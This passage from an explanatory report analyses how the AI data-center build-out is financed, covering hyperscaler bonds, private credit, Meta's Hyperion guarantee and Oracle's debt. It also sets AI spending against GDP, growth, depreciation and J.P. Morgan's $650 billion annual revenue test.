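- In June, Research expected about $250 billion from hyperscalers, of which $100 billion would come from outside the United States.
- On 5 August, Jackson and Liu expected $279 billion.
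- Two days later, Research strategists led by Erica Spear expected $317 billion, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026).

The November report, which uses a wider count, puts AI companies' investment-grade bonds at $368 billion in 2026 and forecasts $450 billion for 2027. The original estimate of $1.5 trillion over five years averaged $300 billion a year, so it was too low from the start. The June estimate of $2.1 trillion looks better. The first two years would total $818 billion, leaving about $430 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, slightly less than the 2027 forecast.

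The June estimate for structured products has held up less well. It was $60 billion a year, but the strategists now expect only $25 billion to $35 billion in 2027. They also expect $65 billion of leveraged finance that year, close to the June average of $70 billion. Together with the bonds, that makes about $545 billion from public markets. Spread evenly over five years, the $4.1 trillion would be $820 billion a year, so private credit and other alternative lenders would have to provide about $275 billion, almost a fifth of the $1.4 trillion. The estimates are therefore consistent, but they rely heavily on these lenders, whose activity is the hardest for outsiders to see.

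Whether investors will keep buying is less certain. In August 2026, ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026) reported J.P. Morgan's view that hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of investment-grade debt, and that recent weakness in AI bonds reflected pricing rather than a market that had reached its limit. By J.P. Morgan Asset Management's figures, hyperscalers' spreads, the extra interest they pay over government bonds, had widened by about 0.3 percentage points during the year, against 0.02 for the investment-grade market as a whole. Buyers had typically ordered 3.5 to 4.5 times the bonds on offer in the first half, but ordered only 1.4 times the amount on offer in the first hyperscaler deal of the second half.

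Investors may already own as much of a company's debt as they want, even if its balance sheet has room for more. By November the strategists themselves were writing about the limits of the debt market. Companies have responded partly by borrowing abroad. In February, Alphabet sold £1 billion of 100-year bonds in London, where pension funds and insurers like very long debt, and received orders for nearly ten times that amount.

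Weaker borrowers have a thin margin because private credit and leveraged finance cost about 10% a year, while annual rent on a leased data center is only 11% to 12% of what it cost to build. Investment-grade bonds yield about 6.55%, so a project can borrow more cheaply if a stronger company guarantees its debt or lease, which gives it access to the investment-grade market. J.P. Morgan counts about $372 billion of such support across the AI industry, $267 billion of it related to graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip. These guarantees also mean that trouble at one company can spread to others.

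### Meta's Hyperion and Oracle

Meta's Hyperion project shows how a strong company can support a data center without reporting the data center's debt. In *Smothering Heights*, Cembalest examines the contracts behind the $27 billion that Blue Owl's side of the joint venture borrowed.

Meta leases the site for four years at a time, starting when construction finishes in 2029, and may renew or leave at the end of each term. Lenders would not normally finance a huge building on a four-year lease, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves and selling the site does not raise enough to repay the bondholders, it covers the shortfall. The guarantee shrinks over time and ends after 20 years, but it always exceeds the outstanding debt. Cembalest concludes that in most cases the bondholders are in much the same position as if Meta had signed a long lease and agreed to pay all the running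 costs.

S&P, the rating agency, does not count the $27 billion as Meta's debt. In 2029 it will add the present value of an assumed eight years of rent to that debt. It leaves out the guarantee because it expects the site to be worth more than the guaranteed amount. Cembalest prefers to look at "real economics rather than financial engineering," so he adds the full $27 billion now.

He divides net debt (debt minus cash and securities) by a year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or EBITDA. At the start of 2025 Meta had more cash than debt. By the third quarter the ratio was 6.6%. Adding the $30 billion of bonds that Meta sold in October raises it to 37%, and adding Hyperion as well raises it to 63%. These increases imply EBITDA of roughly $100 billion, so each $1 billion of debt adds about one percentage point.

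To reach 37%, Cembalest in effect treats the $30 billion from the bond sale as already spent. Selling bonds does not change net debt at first, because the company holds the proceeds as cash. Given how fast Meta is building, the figure is a fair guide to where the ratio was heading, but it makes the jump look more sudden than it was.

Cembalest's disagreement with S&P is also small, and is mainly about when to count the debt. S&P estimated that its own adjustment, if made immediately, would raise Meta's debt by 0.2 times yearly earnings, and Cembalest's adds 0.26 times. Meta can afford either increase, since the median S&P 500 company owes twice its yearly earnings, and S&P would consider a downgrade only after an increase of about 1.0 times.

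However, Meta pays about one percentage point more in interest under this arrangement than on its ordinary bonds, apparently to keep the debt off its balance sheet. The extra interest is worth about $3.5 billion today. The bondholders have no first mortgage on the site. They could also lose money if the site isn't sold and an appraiser values it too highly, because Meta would then owe them less.

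Oracle generates far less free cash flow than the other hyperscalers, and in 2025 it began borrowing heavily through loans, bonds and project finance to build capacity for OpenAI. In one week that November, investors were ready to provide $18 billion for a single campus. By August 2026 S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating, and its bonds traded at spreads close to those of bonds rated below investment grade. Spear's team still recommended holding more Oracle debt than the market average and said they were willing to be patient.

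Lenders' exposure to Oracle and OpenAI is set to grow. Four of the seven new investment-grade data-center financings that Spear's team expected in August were for sites that Oracle is developing with OpenAI. Hamid's team wrote in 2025 that their biggest fear was a repeat of the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed and many then defaulted. J.P. Morgan Asset Management notes that only 7% of that fiber was in use in 2002, whereas tenants have already leased more than 80% of the data-center capacity under construction. The leases protect lenders, but only as long as the tenants can pay the rent, and at the start of 2026 OpenAI was not yet earning the $60 billion a year it had promised Oracle.

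## AI spending against the economy and the revenue it must earn

Whether tenants such as OpenAI can keep paying rent depends on how much AI eventually earns. Cembalest has compared AI spending with the American economy and earlier building booms, and J.P. Morgan's credit strategists have calculated how much revenue would justify it.

### Spending as a share of GDP

On the first page of *Smothering Heights*, a chart by Cembalest compares US technology capital spending in 2025 with peak-year spending on earlier American projects, all as a percentage of GDP. The projects are 1930s public works such as the Hoover Dam, the Manhattan Project (1944), farm electrification (1949), the Apollo moon program (1964) and the interstate highways (1966). He writes that tech spending in 2025 roughly equaled all of them combined. The chart also shows broadband investment in 2000, which is not included in that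 total.

The sum combines peaks from different decades, so the country never spent that share of GDP on these projects in any one year. A peak-year figure also doesn't show how long each program lasted. The Manhattan Project took about four years, while highway construction went on for more than thirty. A program that costs 2% of GDP a year for three years uses 6% of one year's GDP in total, but one that costs 0.5% a year for thirty years uses 15%. The AI figure is for 2025, which was not the peak year, so the comparison makes AI spending look smaller relative to the earlier projects.

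The chart also compares special government programs with an industry's normal investment, which included replacing computers long before ChatGPT. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-center buildings at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The AI boom therefore accounts for about 1.2% of GDP, which is the fairer figure to compare with Apollo's spending.

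Cembalest does not define "tech capex" on the chart, but the 2025 bar must cover something narrower than all private investment in information-processing equipment and software. The chart's scale stops at 2.4% of GDP, while the scale of another chart in the same paper, which covers all of that investment, starts at 3.2%.

Definitions also affect the comparison with the telecom boom. In September 2025, Chase (2025) estimated that telecom investment had peaked at 2.67% of GDP and energy investment at 4.75%, and called AI spending low by comparison. A year later, J.P. Morgan Asset Management described the AI build-out as larger, relative to the economy, than telecom at its peak. AI spending had grown a great deal in between, but Klein's figure of 2.5% is still below Chase's telecom peak. It is above Cembalest's figure for broadband, which can be at most 2.4% because his scale ends there.

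Vanguard, the fund manager, avoids relying on single years by comparing booms by how long they had been running. AI investment had risen by about 1.1 percentage points between its third and fourth years. Railroads and postwar car manufacturing each peaked at about 1.3 points near year five, and telecoms peaked at about 1.2 points slightly later. AI investment has risen faster than investment in most of these booms, but by this measure it had not yet passed their peaks.

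Van Nieuwerburgh compares averages over many years and gets a much larger result. He expects US AI investment to average 3.63% of GDP from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country spent on its canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecom booms. This depends on his forecast that the US will invest $10.3 trillion over the period, or about $1.3 trillion a year. J.P. Morgan's credit strategists expect $1.4 trillion a year for the whole world. If both figures are right, all other countries together would spend only about $100 billion a year.

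### Spending as a share of growth

AI investment adds to GDP growth only in years when it rises, however large its share of GDP. If investment worth 2% of GDP rises by a quarter, it adds half a percentage point to growth that year, but nothing the next year if it stays at the new level. The credit strategists think spending could be flat from 2028, which would end AI investment's contribution to growth.

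Cembalest calculates that tech capital spending supplied 40% to 45% of US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, up from less than 5% in the same part of 2023. Later in the paper, he estimates that the economy, which grew by 2.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, would have grown by 1.8% without above-trend tech spending. The difference is half a point, or about 22% of growth. This share is lower mainly because it leaves out the growth in tech spending that would have happened anyway, though the periods also differ slightly.

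Tech investment's share of growth also depends on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. Gizmodo reports an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that information-processing equipment and software made up 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, when growth elsewhere was weak. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI-related investment made up 39% of growth in the third quarter. For the year to the second quarter of 2026, James Knightley of the bank ING estimates a share of 50.2% using a broad definition of tech investment and 44% using a narrower one. Both definitions include software, although Klein finds that software investment has only continued its earlier trend.

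None of Cembalest's or Furman's figures account for imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, statisticians add the price to investment and subtract the same amount as an import. The purchase itself leaves GDP unchanged. Cembalest is aware of how much equipment comes from abroad (one of his headings reads "The revolution will be imported"), but his growth figures use investment alone. J.P. Morgan Asset Management also cautions that not every dollar of AI spending becomes US GDP.

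The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board estimate that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to that growth and that net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Axios' wording implies that the 0.73 already excludes those imports. In that case, AI supplied about 35% of growth. If all the equipment had been American, the economy would have grown by 2.55%, with AI supplying about 46% of that. If the 0.45 must still be subtracted from the 0.73, AI supplied only 13% of actual growth.

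Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, goes further and puts the contribution of AI investment to growth in 2025 at "basically zero". Economists can't calculate the contribution precisely because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. But Axios reports that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, so the adjustment for imports is bound to be large. Cembalest's 40% to 45% is a reasonable measure of how much tech companies added to demand, but it overstates how much growth the United States would lose if they stopped spending, since many of the canceled orders would be for foreign goods.

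### The $650 billion test

In November 2025, J.P. Morgan's credit strategists used their forecast of $5.1 trillion in AI investment to estimate the revenue that investment would need to earn. A 10% return on "our modeled AI investments through 2030" would require about $650 billion a year "into perpetuity", according to a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware. The strategists equated this to 0.58% of global GDP, or $34.72 a month from every iPhone user.

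The arithmetic in the comparisons is correct. They imply a world economy of $112 trillion and 1.56 billion iPhone users, close to the 1.5 billion in OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend, says $650 billion in annual revenue*. They only illustrate the scale, since the strategists expected businesses to pay most of the money. When J.P. Morgan Asset Management repeated the $650 billion figure in January 2026, it described a 10% return on "current AI investments", which suggests the target applied to money already spent.

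The strategists' full calculation is not public. In the simplest reconstruction, a 10% return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion a year, which leaves $140 billion of the $650 billion for everything else. Electricity could take much of that. At a 60% load factor, the forecast 122 GW would use about 640 TWh a year, which would cost $96 billion at the average US price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, although large users usually pay less.

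The revenue target is 12.7% of the investment each year, slightly more than the 11% to 12% of construction cost that developers charge in rent for a leased data center. But most of the money goes on computers, which must be replaced repeatedly for revenue to continue "into perpetuity". This way of valuing the investment is better suited to a building, which lasts for decades and whose tenant often pays the running costs.

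If half of $5 trillion buys equipment that lasts five years, replacing it costs $500 billion a year. Adding a 10% return on the full $5 trillion brings the revenue needed to $1 trillion a year, before electricity, staff and taxes. The table repeats this calculation, which is not J.P. Morgan's, with other assumptions. The two-thirds share is Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a typical AI campus.

| Share spent on equipment | Lifetime | Replacement cost per year | Revenue needed before running costs |
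|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 years | $833 billion | $1.33 trillion |
| Half | 5 years | $500 billion | $1.00 trillion |
| Half | 6 years | $417 billion | $0.92 trillion |
| Two-thirds | 5 years | $667 billion | $1.17 trillion |
| Two-thirds | 6 years | $556 billion | $1.06 trillion |

A more exact method lowers the total somewhat. The constant yearly payment that recovers the cost of an asset over *n* years and also earns a return *r* on the money not yet recovered is

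payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Recovering the cost of $2.5 trillion of equipment over five years, with a 10% return, takes about $660 billion a year. A 10% return on the other $2.5 trillion, which is treated as lasting forever, adds $250 billion a year, for a total of $910 billion.

Either way, the revenue needed is well above $650 billion unless replacement becomes much cheaper. That could happen because each generation of chips does more work per dollar, so owners could match their old capacity for less than they first paid. But competition could stop them from keeping the savings if customers expect the newest models and rivals cut prices. The amount invested has also grown to $7 trillion in the strategists' latest total, on which a 10% return alone is $700 billion a year.

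### Depreciation and the "metaverse moment"

Cembalest counts $1.3 trillion of capital spending and research and development by four hyperscalers between late 2022 and the end of 2025, much of it for generative AI. He warns that if profits don't follow, the companies could face a "metaverse moment" like that of 2022, when the seven largest technology stocks fell by half. He considers this the most immediate of his four main risks. The analogy is loose, since only Meta had invested heavily in virtual worlds and interest rates were also rising steeply that year. The stakes have since increased, as he later counted $870 billion for a single year, two-thirds of the earlier total.

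Cembalest found little direct evidence about profits. As far as he could tell, Microsoft was the only hyperscaler that disclosed its AI revenue. Surveys of companies that use AI conflicted. An MIT study, based on 153 survey responses and 52 interviews, found that 95% of organizations were getting no return. In a Wharton survey of 801 managers, about three-quarters of large and medium-sized companies reported a positive return. Cembalest trusts neither as a substitute for data on actual spending and profits.

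Reported profits also depend on depreciation, the accounting rule that spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life. A company that buys $6 billion of chips records a cost of $1 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, but $2 billion a year if it expects them to last three. Between 2020 and 2025, Google and Microsoft raised the expected life of their equipment from three years to six, and Meta raised it from three to 5.5. Amazon raised it from four to six, then cut it to five.

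Cembalest calculates that earnings per share would fall by 6% to 7% at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and by 17% at Oracle, if the companies depreciated over three years all the GPUs and networking equipment they had bought since January 2023. He had to assume how much of their capex went on AI and on each kind of equipment. The results suggest that depreciation was a manageable problem for most of them in 2025, but the calculation excludes equipment bought since then, and capex has roughly doubled.

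The revenue test depends on how long the chips actually earn money. Shorter accounting lives would not change how much cash the companies have spent. Cembalest notes that NVIDIA's older A100 chips still run at high utilization and cover their costs after two or three years, and that owners can move aging chips to less demanding work. But most of the rental prices he lists fell by 20% to 25% in the year to December 2025. If rents kept falling by 25% a year, a chip would earn less than a quarter of its original rent after five years. He also mentions a possible failure rate of about 9% a year, which would leave 62% of chips working after five years.

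The short life of AI chips also changes how AI spending compares with earlier investment booms. Carson Group's *Surfing the AI Wave, and Avoiding a Wipeout* puts AI investment below the railroad peak as a share of GDP, but above all the earlier booms it charts after accounting for depreciation. Bankrupt railroads left track that others could use for decades, while AI companies that fail will leave buildings and power connections but chips that will soon be obsolete.

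The September 2026 study of past investment booms by J.P. Morgan Asset Management, from the group that Cembalest chairs, finds that early leaders ran into trouble in nearly every case. Some industries then went through years of failures and mergers, while others quickly settled on one dominant company. The group thinks the hyperscalers' wealth protects this boom from the defaults that ended earlier ones, but also prolongs any overinvestment. Jared Gross, the group's co-chair, says in Chief Investment Officer's *Steering a Course Through the AI Capital Investment Boom* that even the strongest hyperscalers will one day reach the limit of what they can subsidize, and that competition between AI models will push prices down.

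### The case that the spending will pay

Goldman Sachs argued in October 2025 that the AI spending boom was not too big. In Cembalest's summary, its economists estimate that AI will raise US productivity by 15% and generate revenues with a net present value of $8 trillion. This is compatible with Hatzius's figure of "basically zero", which refers to how much the building work added to growth in one year, before most of the productivity gains.

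At a 10% discount rate, $8 trillion is worth $800 billion a year forever. That would pass the strategists' test but fall short of the $1 trillion that includes replacing equipment. The comparison is rough, since Goldman may have used another rate and may already have deducted some costs. It also assumes that data-center owners keep all the gain, although competition usually passes much of it on to customers. Cembalest agrees that productivity has grown faster since ChatGPT appeared but says this could be "entirely coincidental".

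According to Estrada, J.P. Morgan Research said in June 2026 that the hyperscalers' profitability remained intact, with operating cash flow expected to pass $900 billion by 2027. That figure is measured before capital expenditure and includes cash from Google's and Meta's advertising and Amazon's retail business. It is good evidence that the companies can survive a disappointing investment, but it doesn't show that AI data centers earn a 10% return.

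Revenue from cloud computing is more direct evidence. Gupta and Roberts report that it grew by 48% at the three largest providers in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and that customers had signed contracts for nearly $1.7 trillion of future business. Spread evenly over five years, those contracts would bring in about $340 billion a year. Customers are clearly using the new capacity, whereas most of the fiber laid in the telecom boom went unused.

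Some of those customers are AI developers that pay with money raised from investors. According to Cembalest, OpenAI began 2026 with annual revenue of $10 billion to $20 billion and $1.4 trillion in commitments to partners. He called it the largest single corporate risk to the AI boom. OpenAI expected revenue of $90 billion in 2027, up from the $60 billion it had forecast months earlier, but that is only 14% of $650 billion. Adding OpenAI's sales to those of its cloud suppliers would count some of the same money twice, so the best test is how much final users pay.

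American finance chiefs expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026, 50% more than the year before, according to a survey cited by J.P. Morgan Asset Management. At that rate, $650 billion in revenue would require 325 million employees, about twice as many as work in the United States. After two more years of 50% growth, spending would reach $4,500 per employee. Revenue of $650 billion would then require 144 million employees, and $1 trillion would require 222 million.
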